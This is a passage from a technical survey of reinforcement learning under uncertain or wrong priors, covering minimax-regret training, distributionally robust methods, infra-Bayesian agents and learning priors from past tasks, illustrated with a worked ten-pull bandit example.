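An exact agent tuned to any of these distributions would lose nothing on the other three, so the hard specialist's losses must come from its training. One possible reason is that the hard version gives a weaker training signal, since choosing the wrong arm loses only 0.2 per pull, compared with 0.8 in the easy version.

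Wang and colleagues tried 100 training settings, chose the best five on 150 episodes, and averaged their scores on another 150. Using separate episodes avoids the upward bias from picking the highest noisy scores. However, they chose the best five separately for each pair of training and test distributions. A designer who doesn't know the test distribution could not do this, so the matrix may understate the losses agents would have in use.

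A prior can also change which algorithm is best. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) compared five algorithms on a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain, and repeating it at the far end gives a reward of 1 per step. The other action returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. Each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2. The algorithms had to learn these probabilities over 1,000 steps, and each result is an average over 100,000 runs.

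Kawaguchi and Araya-López first compared the algorithms under a weak uniform prior, where the best possible total was about 368. Their own algorithm, POT, which explores least, earned the most, with 347.5. BOLT, BEB and MBIE-EB followed with 345.7, 342.3 and 336.5. VBRB, which explores more to guard against a misleading prior, came last with 326.4. When they made the same uniform prior stronger, so that it took more data to overcome, the ranking reversed, with VBRB the best and POT the worst.

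The strength of the prior determines how quickly an agent gives up the false belief that all five next states are equally likely. In the first test, each state had a prior weight of 0.02, so observing a move once raises its estimated probability from 0.2 to 0.93. With a weight of 1, the estimate rises only to 0.33. The true probability of the intended move is 0.8.

All the runs used the same chain, so differences in difficulty can't explain the reversal, and the mismatch loss equals the ordinary regret, about 20 for POT and 41 for VBRB under the weak prior. These figures are optimistic, because Kawaguchi and Araya-López chose each algorithm's settings by its performance on that chain. They also point out that the chain does not penalise excessive exploration much. In a problem that penalises it more, VBRB might not have the same advantage under a misleading prior.

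## Choosing a training distribution that limits the worst loss

A designer who has no reliable information about how often each environment will occur can look for a policy whose loss stays small under every distribution, and choose the training distribution to produce it. Statisticians call this the minimax-Bayes approach and set it up as a game. The designer picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks an environment distribution without seeing the policy. The opponent is only a device for working out a guarantee, so the designer doesn't have to believe that the world is hostile. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis studied such worst-case priors for MDPs in 2014, and Kleine Buening and colleagues later developed much of the basic theory and two algorithms.

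### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that if nature tries to minimise the agent's return, it could choose environments where all rewards are zero. Suppose that some machines in the ten-pull example are dead, meaning that neither arm ever gives a reward. Every policy earns 0 on a dead machine, so all policies have the same worst-case return and the designer has no basis for choosing between them. Dead machines don't affect worst-case regret, because the oracle also earns 0 on them and every policy's regret there is 0.

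Worst-case return is a poor objective even without dead machines. Always playing safe earns 5 on every machine, while trying the risky arm once earns 4.5 on a bad one. A designer who maximises worst-case return therefore never tries the risky arm, which earns half a point more on bad machines but five points less on good ones. Minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, accounts for both the small gain and the larger loss.

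### Solving the ten-pull game

Only two policies matter in the example, and their regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Good environment | Bad environment | Bayesian regret at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 0 | 5p |
| Try the risky arm once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5(1 − p) |

A designer who knew p would pick the policy with the smaller Bayesian regret. The least favourable prior is therefore the p that makes the smaller of the two regrets as large as possible. This is p = 1/11, where both regrets equal 5/11, or about 0.45.

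The designer can guarantee the same figure by randomising. A policy that tries the risky arm with probability x, and otherwise always plays safe, has a regret of 5(1 − x) on good machines and 0.5x on bad ones. Both equal 5/11 when x = 10/11, so the Bayesian regret is 5/11 whatever p is.

Here a is again the worst loss from never trying the arm, and b is the worst loss from trying it at once. The least favourable prior is the switching point b/(a + b), the minimax policy tries the arm with probability a/(a + b), and the minimax regret is ab/(a + b). All three depend only on the rewards, so the prior of 1/11 is not an estimate of the fraction of machines that are good.

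Training a network on the least favourable prior can produce a policy whose worst-case regret is far above the minimax value. At that prior, p = 1/11, both policies in the table are Bayes-optimal, so training could produce either of them. The always-safe policy would have a worst-case regret of 5, eleven times the minimax value. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that, with finitely many policies, the least favourable prior lies at a corner where at least two policies are tied, and the minimax policy has to mix them.

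Training with any q strictly between 1/11 and 1 avoids the tie and produces the policy that tries the risky arm once. This policy has a worst-case regret of 0.5. Randomising lowers this regret by less than 0.05. The next table gives the mismatch loss of all three policies.

| True p | Always safe | Try once | Minimax (try with probability 10/11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
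| 1/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |

The guarantee requires accepting a loss in the rows where a nominal prior would have been right. A designer who correctly believed that p was 0.05 loses 0.20 per episode by switching to the minimax policy, as does one who correctly believed that p was 0.5.

The guarantee also depends on which environments the designer lists. Adding the trap, in which the first risky pull pays 0 and ends all payments, raises the minimax regret from 0.45 to 2.5, however rare traps really are. Trying the risky arm at once loses 5 in the trap, and never trying it loses 5 in the good environment. If these two environments are equally likely and the bad environment is left out, every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least 2.5. One policy that achieves 2.5 plays safe five times and then tries the risky arm, even though it has seen no sign that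 the machine has changed. This policy is a compromise between two extreme cases, and few designers who have any opinion about how common traps are would choose it.

### When the order of moves does not matter

A game has a value if the designer can guarantee as low a regret when moving first as when moving second. The lowest regret a designer can guarantee without knowing the prior then equals the regret of an optimal designer who knows the prior and faces the worst one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value, for both return and Bayesian regret, when there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the reward function is known and the horizon is fixed. They write a randomised policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The expected regret is then a sum of terms that each contain one probability chosen by the designer and one chosen by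 nature, so the standard minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

This proof requires randomised policies. In the ten-pull example, the best deterministic policy guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, while nature can force a loss of only 5/11, so the game restricted to deterministic policies has no value. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that this is generally true, but the trap version is an exception.

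The game scored by mismatch loss has no value either, unless one policy is optimal in every environment. If nature moves first, the designer can play the Bayes-optimal policy and lose nothing, but if the designer moves first, nature can make the loss at least 5/11 in the example. A designer can still minimise the worst-case mismatch loss. For any fixed policy, mismatch loss and Bayesian regret are both largest when nature picks a single environment instead of a mixture, and the two measures are equal there, so the minimax policy for Bayesian regret is also minimax for mismatch loss.

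Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend the result to continuous states and actions. They describe each environment by a parameter and require the set of parameters to be compact. The regret must also be bounded and, for each policy, vary continuously with the parameter. Under these conditions, a small shift in nature's distribution changes the expected regret only slightly, and the set of distributions is compact, so they can apply a more general minimax theorem. The earlier bandit, where a safe payment of 0.501 instead of 0.5 identifies a good machine, violates the continuity condition because a policy can react to the exact payment.

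The theorem implies that if some algorithm, given the correct prior, has a Bayesian regret of at most K for every prior, then the minimax regret is also at most K. For example, in a bandit with A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the correct prior has a total Bayesian regret of at most √(TA ln A / 2) over T pulls. Some policy therefore achieves the same bound without knowing the prior. For two arms and ten pulls, the bound is about 2.6. The argument doesn't identify the policy, and Thompson sampling with one fixed prior may do worse.

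### Gradient descent-ascent

The first algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues adjusts the policy and the prior together. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw some environments from the current prior and run the current policy in them.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the regret. The oracle's return doesn't depend on the policy, so this is an ordinary policy-gradient step.
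3. Change the prior slightly in the direction that raises the regret, then project it back onto the valid probability distributions.

With finitely many environments, the gradient with respect to each environment's prior weight is the policy's regret in that environment. The prior therefore moves towards the environments where the policy does worst compared with the oracle. Calculating the regret requires the optimal return of each sampled environment, but not a Bayes-optimal policy.

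The algorithm returns one policy and prior, chosen at random from all those it has visited. The ten-pull example shows why it doesn't return the last pair. Let η be the step size and treat the probability x of trying the risky arm as the policy's only parameter. One round changes x by 5.5η(p − 1/11) and p by −5.5η(x − 10/11). These steps move the pair in an outward spiral around the solution, and each round multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + (5.5η)²) until it reaches a boundary. Over a long run with small steps, the average of x still comes close to 10/11, so a designer could draw one of the visited policies at random for each episode. Keeping a single drawn policy is riskier, since one with x = 0.5 has a regret of 2.5 on every good machine.

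Kleine Buening and colleagues prove convergence only to an approximately stationary point, when the set of environments is finite and the policy has separate parameters for every history. Because the gradients come from sampled environments and are noisy, the leading term in the number of rounds grows with the tenth power of the horizon and the eighth power of 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy. They have no guarantee for neural networks or for priors over infinitely many environments.

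### Cutting planes

The second algorithm requires a way to compute the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior, which limits it to short horizons. It keeps a region of priors that could still be the least favourable one and repeatedly cuts part of it away:

1. Choose a prior near the centre of the region and compute its Bayes-optimal policy.
2. Work out that policy's regret in each environment. Its Bayesian regret at any other prior is a weighted average of these figures, so it is linear in the prior.
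3. Discard every prior where this average is lower than at the centre. At such a prior the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as the policy from step 1, so the lowest achievable regret there is below the lowest achievable regret at the centre.

With two environments, the method amounts to repeated halving. In the ten-pull example it runs as follows.

| Prior tried | Bayes-optimal policy | Remaining interval |
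|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Try once | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Try once | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | Try once | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | Always safe | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.09375 | Try once | 0.0625 to 0.09375 |

The interval converges to 1/11. The designer still has to mix the two policies found during the search so that their regrets balance, because the policy for the last prior tried could be the always-safe one.

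With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the region's volume with high probability, but in many dimensions the region's width can shrink much more slowly. The priors over 16 environments form a 15-dimensional region, and shrinking its width to 1% of the original in every direction could take about 170 cuts at the guaranteed rate. Each cut requires a Bayes-optimal policy. If the available policies are only within ε of optimal, the lowest regret achievable under the resulting prior is within ε of the lowest achievable under the least favourable prior.

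### Experiments with worst-case priors

Kleine Buening and colleagues first looked for the least favourable prior in bandits whose arms give a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Pulls continue forever, and later rewards count less. The Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal policy in this setting. They modelled each arm's success probability with a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform distribution as Beta(1, 1).

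For two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both arms, which is close to uniform with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. Regret was highest when the arms had identical priors, which gave the agent no initial reason to prefer either. The parameters of the worst prior increased with the discount factor and the number of arms, concentrating the success probabilities nearer the middle. This is probably because a patient agent can explore long enough to tell very different arms apart, so it has much difficulty only with similar ones.

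These results suggest that training on a uniform prior is a reasonable way to limit the worst loss for this particular bandit. However, the search considered only independent Beta distributions, and the loss might be larger if the true prior links the arms.

The second experiment used small random MDPs with a reward in only one state. Kleine Buening and colleagues generated five sets of 16 MDPs and, for each set, compared the worst-case Bayesian regret of the minimax policy with that of the policy tuned to a uniform prior. They report that the minimax policy's regret was significantly lower. It could not have been higher, because the minimax policy is defined as the one with the lowest worst-case regret.

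The uniform policy's disadvantage also has a limit. Let V be the minimax regret. A policy tuned to a prior β₀ has a Bayesian regret of at most V under β₀, since the minimax policy achieves that under every prior. No single environment can contribute more than the whole average, so the policy's regret in environment μ is at most

V / β₀(μ).

With a uniform prior over 16 environments, the worst-case regret is therefore at most 16 times the minimax value. A designer can thus limit the worst loss by giving every plausible environment substantial weight, without solving a minimax game. The bound is often loose. In the ten-pull example, a uniform prior gives a bound of 0.91, but the actual worst-case regret is 0.5.

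The third experiment was closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, with five states, two actions, 1,000 steps and unknown transition probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues used gradient descent-ascent to train a minimax policy and a prior together. They compared this policy with the best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst-case prior they had found. They tested the three policies on those two priors, two mixtures of them, a roughly uniform prior over deterministic environments, and a single standard problem called Chain. Across all six tests, the minimax policy was the most robust.

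This comparison is more informative than the one with 16 MDPs, because the deterministic environments and Chain were not the distributions nature had settled on. But six test distributions can't establish a worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues also caution that the solution is approximate and that the game may have no value when nature is restricted to one family of priors. The theorem of Bongole and colleagues assumes that nature can choose any distribution over a compact set, so it doesn't establish whether the restricted game has a value.

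### Training on levels with high regret

Unsupervised environment design applies a similar idea to problems that are too large to list every environment or solve exactly. A program generates training environments, usually called levels, while the agent learns. When the program searches for levels with high regret, it plays the part of nature, and the training distribution changes as the agent improves.

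Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated new level. A designer can substitute the highest return that any trained agent has reached, but this understates the regret. If no agent can yet solve a level, its estimated regret may be zero, and the generator is then unlikely to select it.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that even when the estimates are exact, learning can stall once the agent reaches the minimax regret. The levels with the highest regret are then ones where no policy can reduce it further. The generator keeps selecting these levels, so the agent stops improving on the others.

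In the trap version of the ten-pull example, good machines and traps look the same, so the worst-case regret can't fall below 2.5. Suppose we add some good machines that carry a visible label. An agent could earn 10 on each of these, but one that has learned to play safe for the first five pulls earns only 7.5. Its regret there is 2.5, no higher than on the unlabelled machines. The generator can't increase regret by showing the agent labelled machines, so the agent may never correct this easily avoidable mistake.

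*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* addresses this problem with a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). A BLP policy achieves the minimax regret and also acts consistently with a Bayesian policy on all the other levels. In the example, it would pull the risky arm ten times on every labelled machine. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, produces a BLP policy if it converges, and in the experiments it kept learning where ordinary regret-based training stalled.

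The refinement removes avoidable losses, but a minimax-regret agent still loses reward on levels it can't tell apart. Even if traps are extremely rare, the agent gives up about 2.5 points on each unlabelled good machine to guard against them.

### Sets of distributions around a nominal one

Designers often have a reasonable estimate of the true distribution and want protection only against moderate errors in that estimate. Distributionally robust methods therefore guard against only a limited set of distributions around the estimate. Most of them maximise the worst-case return over that set.

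*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies agents that train in one environment and must perform well in any environment close to it. For each state and action, the probabilities of the next state may differ from those in the training environment by a divergence of at most σ. The agent plans backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP, but replaces the expected value of the next state with the lowest expected value under any probabilities within that limit.

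This guards against a different kind of uncertainty than a wrong prior over fixed environments. Nature can choose the probabilities separately at every state and step, so what happened earlier in the episode need not reveal anything about what comes next. The policies that Ghosh and colleagues consider depend only on the current state and the step number, so they don't adapt to the environment after deployment.

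Robustness also affects how much training data the agent needs. With sets based on the chi-squared divergence, the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues needs on the order of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples to come within ε of the best worst-case return, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. They prove that no online algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For sets based on relative entropy, their upper bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when H = 10. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the true requirement could be far smaller.

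Both kinds of set exclude any next state to which the nominal model assigns zero probability, so neither protects against an environment the designer left out, whatever the value of σ.

Maximising worst-case return has another drawback when the uncertainty is about a prior. Suppose that the nominal p in the ten-pull example is 0.15 and the designer trusts it to within 0.1, so p could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. Return is always lowest at the lowest p, so the policy that maximises worst-case return is the one tuned to 0.05, which always plays safe. A policy that instead minimises the worst mismatch loss over the same interval tries the risky arm with probability 0.80.

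| Rule | Loss at p = 0.05 | Loss at p = 0.15 | Loss at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the nominal prior | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the worst return | 0 | 0.325 | 0.875 |
| Minimise the worst mismatch loss | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

If the nominal prior was right, the policy with the best worst-case return loses 0.325 per episode, while the policy with the smallest worst-case mismatch loss loses only 0.07. Trusting the nominal prior is also reasonable here, since its largest loss is 0.225. When the nominal prior is 0.05, every interval around it includes lower values of p, so the policy with the best worst-case return still plays safe every time, however wide the interval. Optimizing worst-case return therefore can't correct an agent that explores too little.

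Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same change from return to regret for language models. Companies commonly train language models to maximise the score from a learned reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. With too much of this training, the predicted ratings keep rising while the real quality falls. Their method considers all reward functions within a distance δ of the learned one, and minimises the largest gap in expected reward between the policy and the best policy for the same reward function. This gap is the mismatch loss with uncertain rewards in place of uncertain environments.

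Suppose that the reward model scores two possible responses 1 and 0.5, and that the true scores may differ from these by a total of δ = 1. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each response a probability of 1/2, as though the scores contained no information. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the higher-scored response a probability of 3/4. If the reward model was right, the first policy earns 0.75 on average and the second 0.875, while always choosing the higher-scored response earns 1.

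Wang and colleagues used a separate reward model, which played no part in training, to stand in for real preferences. On this model, the regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms, and 0.79 for the method based on worst-case reward. A designer who can't observe real preferences won't know when to stop training to get these peak scores. The experiments also tested errors in the reward rather than in a prior over environments, so they support the general case for regret more than any particular figure for an adaptive agent.

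Wang and colleagues note that minimising worst-case regret is generally much harder computationally than maximising worst-case value, and is NP-hard even for some problems with a single decision. Their own problem avoids this difficulty because it splits into a separate, simple calculation for each prompt. Finding an adaptive policy for a hidden environment can't be split up this way, because one action affects what the agent knows at every later step.

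### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, lets an agent combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty to which it assigns no probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent holds a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest expected return under whichever hypothesis is worst for that policy. If the set contains a single hypothesis, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

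The main technical addition in infra-Bayesianism is its update rule. An ordinary Bayesian discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, but an infra-Bayesian agent still counts their value, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan that was best at the start. Suppose one hypothesis in the ten-pull example gives the good environment a probability of 0.3, and the agent tries the risky arm and receives 1. For that hypothesis, the agent keeps a weight of 0.3 on the observed branch and adds a constant of 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15 for the branch that didn't happen. The hypothesis's total value is 0.3 × 10 + 3.15 = 6.15, the same as before the pull. The agent then rescales its whole set of hypotheses.

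In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms whose success probabilities can change on every pull within known limits, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. Its worst possible regret is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first.

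The Bayesian agents in this comparison had priors concentrated on a single corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, but they argue that the limits alone don't determine a prior, so a Bayesian designer has to add an assumption. The infra-Bayesian agent maximises the worst-case return, so it isn't optimal when judged by regret. An agent that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 would have an expected regret of at most 0.19 per pull.

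A second test measures both the benefit and the drawback of the infra-Bayesian approach. The agent chooses between two arms, one that succeeds with probability 0.7 and one that succeeds with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. The table gives the median regret over a run and the share of runs with a catastrophe.

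| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

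The regrets in the table are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. At those values, an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the observed 65%. The misinformed Bayesian agent therefore seems not to learn that its world is risky until a catastrophe happens.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the correctly informed Bayesian. It loses 0.4 on almost every pull because it learns which arm is better and then avoids it. Minimax regret would help little, because a designer using it to choose between always pulling the better arm and always avoiding it would choose the better arm with a probability of only 0.04.

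The test also puts the Bayesian agents at a disadvantage because their prior was wrong by a factor of 99. Once an agent knows which arm is better, the expected reward from that arm is 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, which falls below 0.3 when that probability exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 5% prior on a risky world would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and a designer who considered catastrophes a serious possibility could easily have chosen such a prior.

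Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a proof of concept. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. They leave larger problems and planning over several steps to future work.

### Averaging with a limit on the worst loss

A Bayesian can reply that a designer who is unsure about the prior should still maximize the average return. A policy's expected return is linear in p, so it depends only on the mean of the possible values. If every p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the mean is 0.5 and the best policy tries the risky arm once. Its mismatch loss, averaged over p, is 0.023, compared with 0.227 for the minimax policy. The minimax policy lowers the worst-case loss from 0.5 to 0.45, but its average loss is about ten times as large.

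The reply is less convincing when the designer's opinion is definite and wrong, as with q = 0.05 and the always-safe policy. For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a 1952 compromise by Hodges and Lehmann, which limits the worst case while still considering the expected result. In the ten-pull example, the designer can keep the prior of 0.05 and make the agent try the risky arm with a chosen probability.

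| Probability of trying | Worst-case loss | Loss if p really is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10/11 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

Up to a probability of 10/11, each extra tenth lowers the worst-case loss by 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.0225 if the prior was right. A designer who trusts the prior completely should therefore add none. One who allows a chance w of facing the worst environment instead should raise the probability to 10/11 if 5w exceeds 0.225(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 4.3%.

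## Estimating and testing the prior with data from deployment

The methods that limit the worst loss are for designers who don't know how often each environment occurs. Once the agent is in use, its episodes can provide evidence about those frequencies. In the ten-pull example, one risky pull shows whether a machine is good, so a designer who sees k good machines among T can estimate p as k/T.

The error in this estimate equals the total variation distance between the estimated prior and the true one. With T machines, its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/T), so halving it takes four times as many machines. If p is 0.5, the error stays below 0.1 in about 95% of samples of 96 machines, and below 0.05 in about 95% of samples of 384.

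Choosing the right policy can take data from far fewer machines than estimating p accurately, because the agent only has to know whether p is above 1/11. If p is 0.5, an estimate from ten machines is below 1/11 only when all ten are bad, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

### Estimating a prior from past tasks

Suppose now that the risky arm pays 1 with a probability that varies from machine to machine. Simchowitz and colleagues model such probabilities with a Beta distribution and estimate its parameters, α and β, by matching moments. They pull an arm n times at the start of each of many episodes, record the total reward, and choose α and β so that the predicted averages of the total and of its square match the observed ones.

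Two pulls on each of many machines are enough to estimate a Beta prior over their success probabilities. Suppose half of all pulls succeed, and both pulls succeed on 30% of machines. If every machine had the same success probability, both pulls would succeed on only 25%. The difference, 0.05, is the variance of the success probability between machines. A Beta distribution with mean 1/2 has variance 0.25/(α + β + 1), so α and β are both 2.

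One pull per machine would not be enough to identify the prior. A success rate of one half fits Beta(2, 2), but it also fits Beta(0.1, 0.1), under which most machines pay out either almost always or almost never. A single pull gives much more information about a machine under the second prior, so the best policy can differ between the two.

For A arms, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the estimated prior is within a total variation distance ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

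C · A² · log(A/δ) / ε²

episodes, where C depends on the true prior. One factor of A comes from dividing the episodes among the arms, and the other from the errors that accumulate across arms.

Their second estimator allows the arms' mean rewards to be correlated. It assumes Gaussian rewards and a Gaussian prior, and uses the rewards from two randomly chosen arms pulled in the first two steps of each episode. The average reward of each arm estimates its prior mean. For the covariance of two arms, the estimator takes the average product of their rewards and subtracts the product of their means. The noise in the two rewards is independent, so it averages out of the product.

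This estimator needs on the order of A⁴/ε² episodes, or A²/ε² if the designer already knows the covariances. With six arms, only one episode in 18 provides data on any particular pair.

The guarantees require a lot of data when combined with the bounds on the loss. To ensure that Thompson sampling loses at most 0.5 over ten steps because of a wrong prior, the bound 2H²ε requires ε = 0.0025, so 1/ε² is 160,000. For a Bayes-optimal policy, the bound 2Hε requires only ε = 0.025, so 1/ε² is 1,600. Both figures must still be multiplied by the constant and the factors that depend on A.

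### What learning the correlations adds

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the Gaussian case on six arms with ten steps per episode. The arms formed two groups of three, and mean rewards within a group had a correlation of 0.9. They ran four versions of Thompson sampling for 10,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times. One version had the correct prior, one had a wrong prior with zero means and no correlations, one learned only the means, and one learned both means and covariances.

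Both learning versions soon overtook the version with the fixed wrong prior, but the one that learned only the means levelled off well below the one that also learned the covariances. With 5,000 exploratory episodes, the version that learned both did about as well in the remaining episodes as the version with the correct prior.

The correlations matter because ten noisy pulls are too few to judge six arms separately. Under the true prior, if the first reward is one point higher than expected, the estimate for each of the other two arms in the same group rises by 0.45. An agent that assumes the arms are independent leaves those estimates unchanged.

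The final comparison leaves out the reward lost during exploration, when the agent chose arms at random. The learning curves are also somewhat optimistic because each point shows the result for the amount of exploration that turned out best, whereas a designer would have to choose that amount in advance.

Another of their experiments shows that learning the correct prior doesn't make up for an unsuitable algorithm. It used 20 arms and 16 possible environments, four of which made up 90% of episodes. Four arms helped to identify the environment but never gave much reward. Thompson sampling never pulls these arms, because none is the best arm in any environment. An algorithm that looks one step ahead does pull them, and after learning the prior it started with the arm that distinguishes the four common environments. With a correct prior, it earned much more reward than any version of Thompson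 sampling.

### Updating the prior from one task to the next

A separate exploration phase isn't always necessary. Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, treat the prior itself as unknown and keep a probability distribution over candidate priors. Their algorithm, MetaTS, repeats three steps:

1. Draw one candidate prior from the current distribution.
2. Run Thompson sampling with that prior for a whole task.
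3. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the observed rewards, then rescale the weights.

Suppose the candidates in the ten-pull example are 0.05 and 0.5, with equal weights. The weight on 0.5 rises to 0.91 if the first machine the agent tries is good and falls to 0.34 if it is bad.

Kveton and colleagues tested the algorithm on bandits with two arms and two possible priors. Under one prior, the first arm's success probability came from Beta(6, 2) and the second arm's from Beta(2, 6), and the other prior swapped them. They ran 20 tasks of 200 pulls each. After only a few tasks, the algorithm's regret per task was close to that of Thompson sampling with the correct prior.

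Learning is this fast because the candidate priors are so different. If one task shows that the first arm succeeds 75% of the time, that result alone favours the first prior by 81 to 1. Learning would take longer if the candidates were more alike, and no amount of data could select a prior missing from the list.

For their theoretical guarantee, Kveton and colleagues force the agent to pull every arm once at the end of each task. They know of no lower bound on how often Thompson sampling with a wrong prior would pull each arm without being forced. In the ten-pull example, forcing the risky pull at the start would lose less reward than forcing it at the end. If p is 0.05, a risky first pull loses 0.225 on average compared with always playing safe, while a risky last pull loses 0.45 because the agent has no pulls left to use what it learns.

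*No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) proposes AdaTS, which keeps a distribution over the prior's parameters across tasks. *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) estimates the covariances from all the bandits together and discards weak correlations. Sharing data helps most with a bandit that has few observations of its own, such as one for a new user of a recommendation system.

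*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the approach to problems with several states. It places a Gaussian prior on the parameters of the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return after each action in each state. It also widens the estimated prior by adding a constant to its variances, because a prior estimated from few tasks can otherwise make the agent too confident.

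Widening a prior can also increase regret. For Thompson sampling in linear-Gaussian bandits, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves that a wide prior adds a burn-in term to the regret but does not multiply the long-run regret. The added regret therefore matters less over a long horizon than over ten steps. The analysis assumes that the wide prior is correct, so it measures the regret from starting with little information rather than the loss from a wrong prior.

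In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, an agent recommends five products in sequence to each customer. Thompson sampling without a learned prior had 32% more Bayesian regret than their algorithm. They report this figure for 200 customers, but their listed settings have 100. Their theory does not explain success after so few customers. With H = 5 steps and N = 200 episodes per customer, it requires on the order of H²N² exploratory tasks, or about a million before constants. The learned prior also slightly outperformed the supposedly correct one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to errors in computing the supposedly correct prior.

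### When past tasks differ from new ones

All these estimators assume that past and future tasks come from the same distribution. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tests what happens when the distributions differ. Its algorithm starts with data from 500 pulls of each arm in a related bandit and an allowance for how much each arm's mean may have changed. In the new bandit, the better arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5. The allowance for the better arm is 0.05.

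| Better arm's mean in the old data | Highest mean the allowance permits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | The agent learns which arm is better |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | The agent still learns which arm is better |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | The agent pulls the worse arm almost every time |

In the last row, even the most favourable estimate from the old data puts the better arm below 0.5. The agent therefore almost never pulls that arm, and its regret grows in proportion to the total number of pulls. The harm was smaller when a learning algorithm had collected the old data, because that algorithm had rarely pulled the arm that looked bad and so left little misleading evidence about it.

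A prior can also be right for a population and wrong for an identifiable group within it. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) discusses drug doses for patients who lack DPD, an enzyme that breaks down certain chemotherapy drugs. A population model that doesn't include a patient's DPD status is wrong for these patients. Checking the prior separately for such groups can reveal errors that don't show in an overall average.

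### A sequential test of the design prior

The weights in MetaTS can also be used to test the design prior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed history under an alternative prior, divided by its probability under the design prior. The policy's action probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the rewards that followed the chosen actions. A designer can therefore compute the ratio for a neural network policy without knowing how the network chooses its actions. In that case, the design prior is the training distribution, and the designer can get the probabilities from the simulator used for training.

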